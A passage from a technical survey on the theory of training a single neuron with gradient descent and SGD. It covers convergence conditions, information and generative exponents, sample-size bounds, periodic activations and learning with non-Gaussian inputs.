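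The slice narrows as w turns away from v and disappears when they point in opposite directions. No input then makes both units active, and the bound is zero. The theorem's bound is also quite loose. Integrating exactly over a slice of angle δ gives α⁴βγ²(δ − sin δ)/8, which is about 14 times larger than the theorem's bound when δ is a right angle.

For a ReLU, the only possible stationary points are v and the origin. The inequality implies that any stationary point other than v has the form w = −av with a ≥ 0. With these weights, the unit is active only on inputs where v·x is negative, and the labels of those inputs are zero. If a > 0, the unit's output on them is too high and a gradient step moves w towards the origin, so w is not stationary.

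### Why the first guarantee is only one half

To use the inequality at every step, one has to keep w away from the direction opposite v. Yehudai and Shamir do this by starting at a distance of less than 1 from v. Then

‖w‖² − 2w·v + 1 < 1

so w·v is positive and the angle is below 90°. Each gradient step reduces the distance to v, which keeps w inside this ball and away from the origin. Under bounds on the inputs and slopes, the distance shrinks exponentially for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and geometrically for ordinary gradient descent.

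SGD needs a more careful argument because a few unlucky examples could push w out of the ball. Yehudai and Shamir divide the run into blocks of about 1/η steps. They show that, with high probability, w stays close to its average path within each block and that the distance to v shrinks by a constant factor from one block to the next. With a small enough step size, SGD gets as close to v as desired with high probability.

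A short random vector lies in the ball if it points even slightly towards v, which happens about half the time. Yehudai and Shamir draw each starting weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2) and state a success probability of at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). Their proof reverses the inequality in a bound on the Gaussian distribution. Correcting this changes the middle term to about 0.8τd, and the probability still approaches ½ as τd goes to zero.

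This argument requires the starting vector to be very short. With the common choice τ = 1/√d, the starting vector has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to v, so its distance from v is about √2. When d = 100, fewer than one in 100,000 such starting vectors lie inside the ball.

### The origin and spherically symmetric inputs

When gradient descent for a ReLU starts exactly at the origin, the result depends on the slope that the program uses at the kink. If the slope is 0, the gradient is zero and the weights never move. If it is 1, the gradient for Gaussian inputs is −v/2, and a single step of size 2 lands exactly on v. Yehudai and Shamir point out that some earlier convergence proofs depended on this special start.

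For any other start with standard Gaussian inputs, the population gradient of a ReLU unit has a closed form:

∇L(w) = ½w − (1/2π)[(π − θ)v + sin θ · w/‖w‖]

The terms parallel to w change only its length. The term in v turns w towards v, so under gradient flow the angle θ between them falls whenever it is strictly between 0 and 180°. The length of w grows whenever it is below (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, which is 0.32 at 90° and 0.05 at 135°. The weights therefore cannot reach the origin unless they start exactly opposite v.

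The table shows a run of gradient descent calculated from the formula. The run is in two dimensions with η = 1 and v = (1, 0), and it starts at an angle of 135°.

| Step | w | Angle to v | Length of w | Distance to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 135° | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 1 | (−0.31, 0.43) | 125° | 0.53 | 1.38 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.32) | 104° | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| 3 | (0.14, 0.31) | 66° | 0.34 | 0.92 |
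| 4 | (0.44, 0.29) | 33° | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 5 | (0.70, 0.19) | 15° | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 6 | (0.85, 0.11) | 7° | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The weights first shrink because the unit gives positive outputs on many inputs whose labels are zero. They grow again once they have turned towards v.

Yehudai and Shamir prove the same behaviour under gradient flow for every spherically symmetric input distribution that meets the density condition. The initial weight vector can have any non-zero length up to 2 and make any angle below 180° with v. Random initialisation with the common choice τ = 1/√d meets these requirements with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d. In 100 dimensions, the angle between a random vector and v is usually within about 6° of a right angle.

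### Inputs with a non-zero mean

The angle between the learned weights and the true weights v can rise during training if the inputs are not spherically symmetric. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions on Gaussian inputs with unit variance and mean (0, 1), with v = (1, 0) and a step size of 0.001. They started from (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0). All three runs reached v, but the angle rose before it fell. Across the runs, it appeared to take every value up to 180°, so no proof could rely on the angle staying below some smaller limit.

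A calculation at w = (−1, 1) shows why. Most inputs have a positive second coordinate, and the unit's output on them is too high, so gradient descent lowers the second weight faster than it raises the first. The downhill direction is about (0.92, −1.66), which turns w towards (−1, 0), the direction opposite v, even though w gets closer to v.

Yehudai and Shamir left open whether gradient descent succeeds with high probability without spherical symmetry. Vardi and colleagues answered this a year later by tracking the loss instead of the angle. Near the origin, a ReLU unit's population loss is

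L(w) = L(0) − ‖w‖ E[σ(u·x)σ(v·x)] + ½‖w‖² E[σ(u·x)²]

where u = w/‖w‖. For small w, the middle term outweighs the last one unless u points almost exactly away from v. With Gaussian inputs, for example, the average in the middle term is 0.16 at 90° and 0.024 at 135°. A short random start therefore almost always has a loss below L(0) in high dimension. Gradient descent with small enough steps never raises the loss, so it can't reach the origin, where the loss is L(0). This raises the success probability from about ½ to 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), meaning that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with d.

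This proof covers bounded inputs that satisfy the density condition and are not too concentrated in any thin slab, and Vardi and colleagues note that it extends to distributions with Gaussian-like tails. It gives little information about how long training takes. For a neuron with a bias and inputs spread uniformly over the unit disc, the guaranteed relative decrease in squared distance to the true weights, per unit of step size, is below 10⁻³⁰.

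In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) analysed plain SGD on one neuron with zero-mean Gaussian inputs whose variance differs by direction. They found that SGD adapts to the covariance automatically, whereas an earlier method had to estimate it separately.

### Adding a bias

Adding a bias to a ReLU unit creates a region of parameters where the unit cannot learn. If every input has length at most c and the bias b is at most −c‖w‖, where w is the vector of the other weights, the unit outputs zero on every input and its gradient is zero. Vardi and colleagues prove that, when the input density is bounded below on the ball of radius c, the only stationary points are the points in this region, the target and the origin. The region is a cone with positive volume, so a random start can land inside it.

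In one example, the inputs are drawn uniformly from a small ball of radius ε. If every starting weight, including the bias, is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then with probability at least ½ − ε√d gradient descent never moves. Without a bias, gradient descent with the same inputs and initialization converges to the true weights v with probability 1.

Starting the bias at zero avoids this immediate failure but does not guarantee success. If the target's bias is very negative, only inputs in a thin cap at the edge of the ball have non-zero labels. About half of all random starts point away from the cap, so the unit is inactive on every input with a non-zero label. The gradient then does not depend on the target's direction, and gradient flow ends in the flat region.

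How much this failure matters depends on the input distribution. If the inputs are uniform over the ball, the cap has so little probability that always outputting zero is nearly optimal. Vardi and colleagues also construct a distribution with half its probability in a cap, for which the loss from this failure can be arbitrarily large.

The loss-based argument also works here, because all points in the flat region have loss L(0). Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore converges to the target from any start with a lower loss. A small random start with zero bias has loss below L(0) with probability 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), provided the target's bias b is not too negative. Specifically, −b/‖v‖ must be at most about 0.1α, where v is the vector of the target's other weights. Vardi and colleagues show that this limit is the best possible up to a constant factor.

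In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) examine how the flat region affects training in practice. Their unit has a bias and a trainable weight on its output. They find no spurious minima when Gaussian data is unlimited and the output weight is always set to its best value. But if the starting angle is large, the boundary between the unit's active and inactive inputs moves far from the origin before it returns. With a finite data set, the boundary can move past every example, after which the unit never recovers. In their simulations with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, success depended strongly on the starting angle, and no unit whose output weight started with the wrong sign recovered the target.

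This fits the theory of Vardi and colleagues. With unbounded Gaussian inputs, the gradient in part of the former flat region is exponentially small instead of zero, so exact gradient flow can eventually leave it. Training on a finite data set can make the gradient there exactly zero again.

When the bias is very negative, the examples need to be weighted differently. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) reweights the inputs at each step as if they came from a Gaussian centred farther out in the direction of w, where the unit is more likely to be active.

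### Activations that are not monotonic

GELU and Swish dip below zero for negative sums, so some terms in the average of (σ(p) − σ(q))σ′(p)(p − q) can be negative. In *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*, Lei Wu shows that gradient descent still succeeds about half the time if the increasing part of the activation sufficiently outweighs the decreasing part. Wu claims that Swish and GELU meet this condition for Gaussian inputs, but the constants in the paper are too small to satisfy it. For Swish with the ordinary sigmoid, the positive part of the bound is at most about 0.002, and the amount subtracted for the dip is 0.11.

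The paper's separate results for Gaussian inputs do cover these activations. One of them starts gradient descent at w = 0. By symmetry, the gradient at any multiple of v is parallel to v, so gradient descent stays on the line through the origin and v, and only the length remains to be found. For Swish and GELU, the loss decreases along the whole segment from 0 to v, and the weights converge exponentially fast. These activations have slope ½ at 0, so the gradient at the starting point does not depend on a programming convention.

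The other result keeps w on the unit sphere and starts it in a random direction. It expands σ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a standard Gaussian. The first three after the constant are

h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6

If cₖ is the coefficient of hₖ and a = w·v, the loss is f(1) − f(a), where

f(a) = c₀² + c₁²a + c₂²a² + c₃²a³ + …

Gradient flow changes a at the rate f′(a)(1 − a²). The coefficients in f are all nonnegative, so f′(a) > 0 for every a > 0 unless σ is constant. For any non-constant activation with a finite second moment, gradient flow therefore converges to v whenever it starts with a > 0, which happens with probability ½.

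If σ has no linear part, gradient descent can fail from the other half of random starts. For σ = h₂ + h₃, the loss is 2 − a² − a³, which has a bad local minimum at a = −2/3, where the loss is 50/27 ≈ 1.85, compared with 2 at a = 0. In high dimension, gradient descent ends at this minimum from nearly half of all random starts.

A strong enough linear part removes such minima. It is strong enough if c₁² exceeds 2c₂² + 4c₄² + 6c₆² + … The two sides are about 0.25 and 0.13 for Swish, and about 0.25 and 0.21 for GELU, so both satisfy the condition. For the ReLU the two sides are equal, and f′ vanishes only at a = −1, directly opposite v. In high dimension a much weaker linear part is enough, because a random start has a close to zero, where c₁² dominates f′. Lei Wu also extends the results for smooth activations to training sets whose size grows polynomially with d.

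A non-zero mean can supply the missing linear part. For example, shifting the square by μ gives (z + μ)² = z² + 2μz + μ², which has the linear term 2μz. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, prove that a random shift gives a broad class of activations a linear part of constant size with high probability. Their method runs SGD first on shifted inputs, to find a direction correlated with v, and then on centred inputs. It recovers v with probability close to ½, using a number of examples nearly proportional to d. They do not show that ordinary SGD would succeed on the shifted inputs alone, because the shift in the trained unit's weighted sum changes as its weights move.

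### Two neurons

Some of these results extend to a sum of two ReLU units. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study fitting two trainable units to two target units whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. For standard Gaussian inputs, they prove that every stationary point where both trainable weight vectors are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle. For these angles, this settles a conjecture from 2017.

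When the initial weights are small, both units first turn towards the average of the two target directions and approach a saddle point there. They then separate, and from typical initial weights each converges to a different target. Training a single ReLU has no such second stage. Li and colleagues analyse gradient flow on the population loss, so their theorem does not give the number of examples training needs.

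The signs of the output weights also matter. In the simplified model of Sandbrink and colleagues, which has unlimited data and optimal output weights, two target units with the same sign produce no spurious minima. If the signs are opposite, both trained units can align with the same target at a minimum, leaving the other target unmatched. With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, many runs fail even when the signs agree.

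## How many examples does SGD need in high dimension?

With Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, one-pass SGD needs roughly d examples for a ReLU, d log d for the square, and d², d³ or a higher power of d for some less common activations. Except in the easiest cases, it uses almost all of these examples to reach any noticeable correlation with the target weights v. Smoothing the loss, reusing examples and transforming the labels can each reduce the number needed. SGD fails for rapidly oscillating periodic activations because the gradient contains almost no information about v.

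Most of this theory assumes standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors w and v of length 1. After each gradient step, the method rescales w to length 1. A single number, the correlation m = w·v, then measures progress. It is 0 when w and v are perpendicular and 1 when they are equal.

### A random start is almost perpendicular to the target

In coordinates where v points along the first axis, m is the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random w they all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/d. At a typical random start, |m| is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. Much larger values are so unlikely that trying many random starts does not help. For the same d, the chance that |m| exceeds 0.1 is about 10⁻²³.

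What happens next depends on the shape of the loss near m = 0. The Hermite polynomials from the previous section, such as h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, give it exactly. The coefficient of hₖ in σ is cₖ = E[σ(z)hₖ(z)], where z is a standard Gaussian number. Let p = w·x and q = v·x be the two weighted sums. They are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation m, and

E[hⱼ(p)hₖ(q)] = mᵏ if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

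To prove this, start from the expansion

e^(tz − t²/2) = Σₖ tᵏhₖ(z)/√(k!)

We write the identity once for p with parameter s and once for q with parameter t, multiply the two, and take the average. The left side becomes e^(stm). On the right, the coefficient of sʲtᵏ is E[hⱼ(p)hₖ(q)]/√(j!k!). The series for e^(stm) contains only terms (stm)ᵏ/k!, in which s and t have the same power, so comparing coefficients gives the result.

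Now expand the population squared loss:

L(w) = ½E[σ(p)²] + ½E[σ(q)²] − E[σ(p)σ(q)] + constant

The first two terms do not depend on w, because p and q always have the same standard Gaussian distribution. Replacing σ by its Hermite sum in the third term gives the loss formula from the previous section, now written in m:

L(w) = constant − (c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …)

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves this formula for every activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. Gradient flow reaches v from any positive m, but the loss can be very flat near m = 0, where a random start lands.

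### The information exponent

For small m, the non-zero term with the lowest power of m outweighs all the others. Its power is the information exponent, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which cₖ is not zero. Four examples show how to find it:

- For the ReLU, c₁ = E[z·max(0, z)] = ½, so the exponent is 1.
- The square equals 1 + √2·h₂. It has no h₁ part, so its exponent is 2.
- The function z²e^(−z²) is even, so c₁ and c₃ are zero. The averages of z²·e^(−z²) and z⁴·e^(−z²) both equal 1/(3√3), so c₂, which is proportional to their difference, is zero too. Since c₄ ≈ −0.05, the exponent is 4.
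- The k-th Hermite polynomial has exponent k, because it is uncorrelated with all the others.

Every increasing activation has exponent 1. In the average of zσ(z), the contributions of z and −z add up to z(σ(z) − σ(−z)), which is never negative, so c₁ is positive unless σ is constant. High exponents require exact cancellations. The cube z³ has exponent 1, but subtracting 3z removes its linear part and raises the exponent to 3. For z²e^(−z²), c₂ is zero only if the target v has length exactly 1, and at any other length the labels have exponent 2.

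### From the exponent to the number of examples

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the information exponent determines how many examples one-pass SGD needs. For exponent 1, any number much larger than d is enough. For exponent 2, SGD needs at least about d log d examples, and slightly more than d(log d)² are enough. For exponent k ≥ 3, it needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, and d^(k−1)(log d)² are enough. With fewer examples than these lower bounds, the correlation stays close to zero throughout the run.

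A rough calculation explains these numbers. Ignoring constants, a step of size η raises m by about ηm^(k−1) on average. But the gradient on a single example has length about √d, and almost all of it is perpendicular to both w and v. The step therefore makes w longer, and rescaling w to length 1 multiplies m by about 1 − η²d/2. After rescaling, m still increases on average only if η is at most about m^(k−2)/d.

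For k ≥ 3, the start is the slowest part. If the initial correlation is m₀, the largest useful step size is about m₀^(k−2)/d, and doubling m₀ takes about 1/(ηm₀^(k−2)) steps. Together these give

number of examples ≈ d/m₀^(2(k−2))

With m₀ = 1/√d, this is d^(k−1). For k = 2, each doubling of m takes about d steps however small m is, and m needs about ½log₂d doublings to grow from 1/√d to a constant. For k = 1, the gain per step does not depend on m, so about d steps of size 1/d are enough.

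| Information exponent | Average gain in m per step | Step size η | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η | 1/d | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | ηm | 1/d | d log d | 6,900 |
| 3 | ηm² | d^(−3/2) | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | ηm³ | d^(−2) | d³ | 1 billion |

The theorem assumes that m is positive at the start, which happens half the time. For an even activation this restriction doesn't matter, since −v is as good an answer as v. But for an odd exponent of 3 or more, SGD drifts towards m = 0 if it starts with negative m.

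The lower bound for k ≥ 3 covers only small steps, and for larger steps the same proof gives a weaker bound of about d^(k/2). Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, extended the d^(k−1) bound to ordinary SGD, without rescaling w and with step sizes up to about 1/√d. Their theorem covers bounded targets and networks with one hidden layer, including single units, for common activations such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. It uses the correlation loss −yσ(w·x), the part of the squared loss that involves both the label and the weights. For weights of length 1 and Gaussian inputs, the two losses have the same population gradient along the sphere, so much of this literature uses the correlation loss, which is simpler.

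### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues divide a run into two phases. The search phase ends with weak recovery, when m reaches a positive value, such as 0.1, that does not shrink as d grows. The descent phase then takes m close to 1, which is strong recovery. If m₀ is a constant, the estimate d/m₀^(2(k−2)) is proportional to d for every k, and they prove that descent takes at most a constant times d examples. For exponents of 2 or more, the share of the data used in descent therefore shrinks to zero as d grows.

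In their simulations with d = 3,000, they gave SGD 300,000 examples for the square and 90 million for z³ − 3z from random starts, and it used almost all of them in the search. When they started from m = 0.5 for both functions, SGD converged quickly and followed nearly the same path as gradient descent on the population loss. A rough initial estimate of v, from any source, therefore greatly reduces the number of examples SGD needs.

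Using the wrong activation can cause a different failure. If the labels come from an activation with coefficients cₖ and the trained unit has coefficients bₖ, the loss contains −bₖcₖmᵏ in place of −cₖ²mᵏ, and these new terms can have either sign. In one of Ben Arous and colleagues' examples, the loss is m⁴ − m² plus a constant, and SGD settles at m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, recovering the direction v only partially. If a linear unit is trained on labels z² − 1, every product bₖcₖ is zero, so the population loss is constant and SGD moves randomly without learning anything.

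### Smoothing the loss and averaging the weights

The d^(k−1) requirement comes from how SGD uses the gradient, and other methods can need fewer examples. Damian, Nichani and colleagues reduced the number to about d^(k/2) for k ≥ 3 in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023). They replace the loss at w with its average over the points w + λz, rescaled to length 1, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w.

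The case k = 3 shows why this helps. Near m = 0, the loss is proportional to −m³ and its slope is tiny. When λ is large, the shifted points have correlation of about (m + λz·v)/λ with the target. Since z·v has mean zero and mean square about 1/d, the average of the cube is

(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³

The new term is linear in m, so the slope no longer vanishes at m = 0. At a random start, smoothing reduces the slope towards v by a factor of about λ and the length of the noisy gradient by a factor of about λ³. The argument works up to λ = d^(1/4), where the signal gains a factor of √d relative to the noise. The number of examples needed falls from d² to d^(3/2). Once m is close to 1, the method turns smoothing off and needs another d/ε examples to bring the loss down to ε. In simulations for exponents 3, 4 and 5, with d from 256 to 8,192, the number of examples needed grew with d at close to the predicted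 rates.

About d^(k/2) examples is the best possible for correlational methods, which use the data only through estimated averages of y·g(x), for functions g of their choice. Gradient descent on the squared loss is correlational because the label enters its gradient only as −yσ′(w·x)x. Damian and colleagues prove how accurate the averages must be, and the usual rule that n examples give an accuracy of 1/√n turns this into a sample size. This conversion is heuristic, because the framework lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas the errors in SGD come from random examples. Barzilai and Shamir list problems on which the framework overstates the difficulty for this reason.

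Averaging the weights achieves a similar reduction without explicit smoothing. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) lets w move over the sphere under strong random noise and a weak pull from the gradient of the full training loss. Because w stays almost perpendicular to v, no single w is useful. But the random motion visits all directions equally and averages to zero, while the pull does not, so for odd k the average of w over a long run points towards v. For even k, the average of w is uninformative by symmetry, so the method uses the leading eigenvector of the average of wwᵀ instead.

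This takes about d^(k/2) examples for even k and √d times as many for odd k, though a second stage removes the extra factor. With only d^(k/2) examples, the average for odd k has a correlation of about d^(−1/4) with v, and by the formula d/m₀^(2(k−2)), SGD can continue from there with another d^(k/2) examples. The method requires a lot of computation because the simulated motion must last for a time of at least order dᵏ. Wei and colleagues conjecture that ordinary mini-batch SGD can succeed with the same number of examples and no added noise.

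### Transforming the labels

Correlational methods use only y itself, but other functions of y can be more informative. Suppose the activation is h₃, with information exponent 3. Squaring the labels gives the activation h₃², whose h₂ part is non-zero, so the exponent is 2. Cubing them gives h₃³, for which E[z(z³ − 3z)³] = 324, so the exponent is 1. A method that cubes the labels first can find v with a number of examples nearly proportional to d, while SGD on the original labels needs about d².

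*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of hₖ(v·x), given the label, depends on the label. For an even activation, v·x and −v·x are equally likely given the label, so the average of h₁ is always zero and the exponent is at least 2. The generative exponent of a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states.

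The function z²e^(−z²) still has generative exponent 4. Almost every label it produces comes from two possible values of |z|, one below 1 and one above, whose probabilities given the label are proportional to 1/|z² − 1|. Their contributions to the conditional average of z² − 1 therefore cancel, so no transformation of the labels can create an h₂ part.

The table compares the sample sizes, ignoring logarithms.

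| Activation | Information exponent | One-pass SGD | Smoothed SGD | Generative exponent | With the best label transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | d | d | 1 | d |
| z² | 2 | d | d | 2 | d |
| h₃ | 3 | d² | d^(3/2) | 1 | d |
| h₄ | 4 | d³ | d² | 2 | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | d³ | d² | 4 | d² |

In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the sample sizes in the last column with a gradient-based method that combines label transformation with random perturbations of the weights. For generative exponent s, it needs about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger. In their simulations with z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted. If only q of the weights in v are non-zero, with q well below √d, a version of the method needs only about q^s examples.

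With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d would always be enough. For s above 2, efficient methods need d^(s/2 − 1) times as many, which is a factor of 1,000 for z²e^(−z²) in 1,000 dimensions. A lower bound of d^(s/2) applies to all statistical-query methods, which may estimate the average of any function of x and y, not just of y·g(x). Efficient algorithms of other kinds might still need fewer examples. The gap affects few activations. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes models with s above 2 as extremely fine-tuned, which fits the exact cancellations in z²e^(−z²).

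### Using an example twice, and the size of the step

SGD can transform the labels by itself if it takes two steps in a row on the same example. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, explain how. Let z = w·x. On the correlation loss, the first step adds ηyσ′(z)x to w. Since ‖x‖² is about d, the weighted sum on the same example changes to about z + ηd·yσ′(z). The second step then contains the factor

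y·σ′(z + ηd·yσ′(z)) ≈ yσ′(z) + ηd·y²σ′(z)σ″(z) + …

The later terms contain y², y³ and higher powers of the label. For polynomial activations, some power of y always achieves the generative exponent s. With suitable activations and step sizes, the number of examples drops to d^(s−1), or to d if s is 1, up to logarithmic factors. Polynomials have a generative exponent of at most 2, so SGD can then learn any of them with a number of examples nearly linear in d.

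The first step has to be large enough. If η is about 1/d, the higher powers of y have a constant weight. If η is much smaller, they are negligible and the method is no better than one-pass SGD. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that the required number of examples passes through intermediate values between these two regimes as η grows.

They also give a method that takes one step on w per example instead of two. The unit has an output weight a, and each example first updates a with step size η and then updates w using the new a. This puts y² into the update of w. For h₃, the method needs about d² examples if η is at most 1/√d. For larger η, it needs about d/η², which is nearly proportional to d when η is close to a constant. A simulation with d = 50 showed the same two regimes.

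These results help to explain why the best known bounds for full-batch gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though it reuses every example at every moment. The terms in y² and y³ that made two-step reuse effective vanish when the steps are infinitely small.

### Full-batch training with the quadratic activation

Two-step reuse cannot help with the square, because the square's information exponent already equals its generative exponent of 2. One-pass SGD needs d log d examples to learn the square, only a factor of log d above the minimum. This factor arises because m doubles about log d times during the search, and each doubling uses about d new examples. Full-batch training could in principle use the same d examples for every doubling.

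Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, examined whether it does, for labels without noise. Their first result is negative. With the activation z², weights on the sphere and the correlation loss, full-batch gradient flow converges to the leading eigenvector of the matrix

A = (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

On average over the data, this matrix has eigenvalue 6 in the direction of v and 2 in every perpendicular direction, so the leading eigenvector should be v. But the labels are squares of Gaussian numbers, and the largest of the n labels is about 2 log n. The example with this label adds about 4d log n/n to the matrix in the direction of its own input, which exceeds 6 if n is much smaller than d log d. The leading eigenvector then depends mainly on a few extreme examples, and its correlation with v tends to zero. Reusing the data gives no advantage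 here.

The problem disappears if the activation levels off. Kovačević and colleagues replace z² by a smoothly truncated version that equals z² up to a fixed limit M and is constant for large |z|. The truncated activation generates the labels as well as the predictions, so no label can be very large. If n/d is at least a constant times M⁴, full-batch gradient flow reaches a correlation close to 1 in absolute value, and the remaining error shrinks as M and n/d grow. The information exponent is still 2, so one-pass SGD needs d log d examples. Reusing data therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but only by a factor of log d.

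For the squared loss, they prove the stronger result that plain full-batch gradient descent recovers the target exactly from a number of examples proportional to d. They start gradient descent from a very small random vector, of length d^(−15), and do not rescale it. While w is short, its weighted sums stay below the truncation limit, and each step acts almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix whose leading eigenvector is close to v. After a number of steps proportional to log d, w points almost along v or −v and has a length comparable to that of v. The distance to v or −v then shrinks geometrically to zero, even though n/d stays fixed.

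No such proof exists for the untruncated square with the plain squared loss, which remains highly non-convex near v when n is proportional to d. Gradient descent succeeded at a fixed ratio n/d in the phase-retrieval simulations of Maillard and colleagues, but they used a normalised loss that also limits the influence of large labels.

### Periodic activations

A rapidly oscillating activation can hide v from gradient methods altogether. Take the unit sin(√d·w·x), with w and v of length 1. The oscillations become faster as d grows, and the average product of the trained unit's output and the label is

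E[sin(√d·p) sin(√d·q)] = e^(−d) sinh(dm)

At a random start, m is about 1/√d and this is roughly ½e^(−d + √d). For d = 100, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The loss is almost flat except near v and −v, where |m| is within about 1/d of 1. The sine has information exponent 1, but its coefficient c₁² = d·e^(−d) is far too small to help. The sample sizes above assume that the coefficients stay fixed as d grows.

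Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that for such targets the gradient is almost the same whatever the direction v, so a gradient method whose gradients have tiny errors follows nearly the same path for every target. His proof assumed that an adversary chose the errors, and it left open whether the actual noise in SGD could help. Barzilai and Shamir proved that it does not. When SGD takes steps of size at most 1/d on the correlation loss for the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, with high probability. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and up to polynomially many units, even if the units are sines.

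With a little noise in the labels, the difficulty extends to all efficient algorithms, under a standard assumption in cryptography. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study the unit cos(2πγ·v·x), with γ at least 2√d, when an adversary may change each label by up to β. If β shrinks no faster than some power of 1/d, any polynomial-time algorithm that predicts noticeably better than a constant would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lattice-based cryptography assumes that no such algorithm exists. For a small constant β, about d log(γ/β) examples contain enough information to learn the unit, but the algorithm that Song and colleagues give for doing so takes time exponential in d.

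If the noise is exponentially small, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with only d + 1 examples. A noiseless label determines γ·v·x up to a sign and a whole number of periods. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the values of γ·v·x at those inputs satisfy a linear equation whose only unknowns are the signs and whole numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, a classical method for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers these unknowns, and solving a linear system then gives v up to sign. The noise must be no larger than about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For d = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The same approach solves noiseless phase retrieval with d + 1 examples.

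### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The formula for the loss in terms of m relies on the inputs being Gaussian, and results for other inputs are less complete. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) extends the theory to all spherically symmetric distributions by replacing Hermite polynomials with functions adapted to rotations. For zero-mean Gaussian inputs whose variance differs by direction, Braun and colleagues give upper and lower bounds that depend on the covariance instead of the dimension. They leave open whether reusing data can achieve the generative exponent in that setting. In *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (2023), Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig prove that SGD can still find v efficiently for some distributions without spherical symmetry, provided σ is known. Their conditions extend those of Yehudai and Shamir.

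Inputs with independent coordinates often behave like Gaussian ones, because a weighted sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) prove in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, over a number of steps proportional to d, the correlation follows the same path as for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and variance. They assume smooth losses, enough finite moments, and starting and target weights spread over many coordinates. If the starting weights are concentrated on a few coordinates, the path can differ even in phase retrieval.

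Their theorem describes the average motion, which governs the descent phase when the exponent is 2 or more. Leaving m = 0 depends on random fluctuations, and Gheissari and Jagannath show by example that these can differ from the Gaussian case even when the weights are well spread. The Gaussian sample sizes therefore may not hold for the search phase, where SGD uses most of its data.

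## What can be guaranteed when no neuron fits the data?

When no neuron fits the data, the best possible guarantee is a loss close to OPT, the lowest loss that any allowed weights attain. If the inputs are well spread, for example Gaussian, polynomial-time methods can bring the loss within a constant factor of OPT. Assuming that certain well-studied problems are as hard as they seem, no polynomial-time method can do this for arbitrary inputs, or get within a small ε of OPT even for Gaussian inputs.

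Each guarantee is that, with high probability, the method returns a function with loss at most C·OPT + ε. More examples and computing time reduce ε but not the factor C.

Reaching OPT + ε (C = 1) requires a method to detect faint patterns, while a larger constant such as C = 2 only requires it to find a strong pattern when some labels are wrong. Suppose a neuron that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. If OPT is 0.49, a method with C = 1 has to find the slight improvement, while C = 2 allows a loss of 0.98, which the zero neuron already beats. If OPT is 0.001, a method with C = 2 has to reach about 0.002, so it must find nearly all of the structure in the labels.

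### Exact training of one ReLU

If some ReLU unit fits every label, linear programming finds its weights, because the conditions on w are all linear. Each example with a positive label requires w·xᵢ = yᵢ, and each example with label zero requires w·xᵢ ≤ 0.

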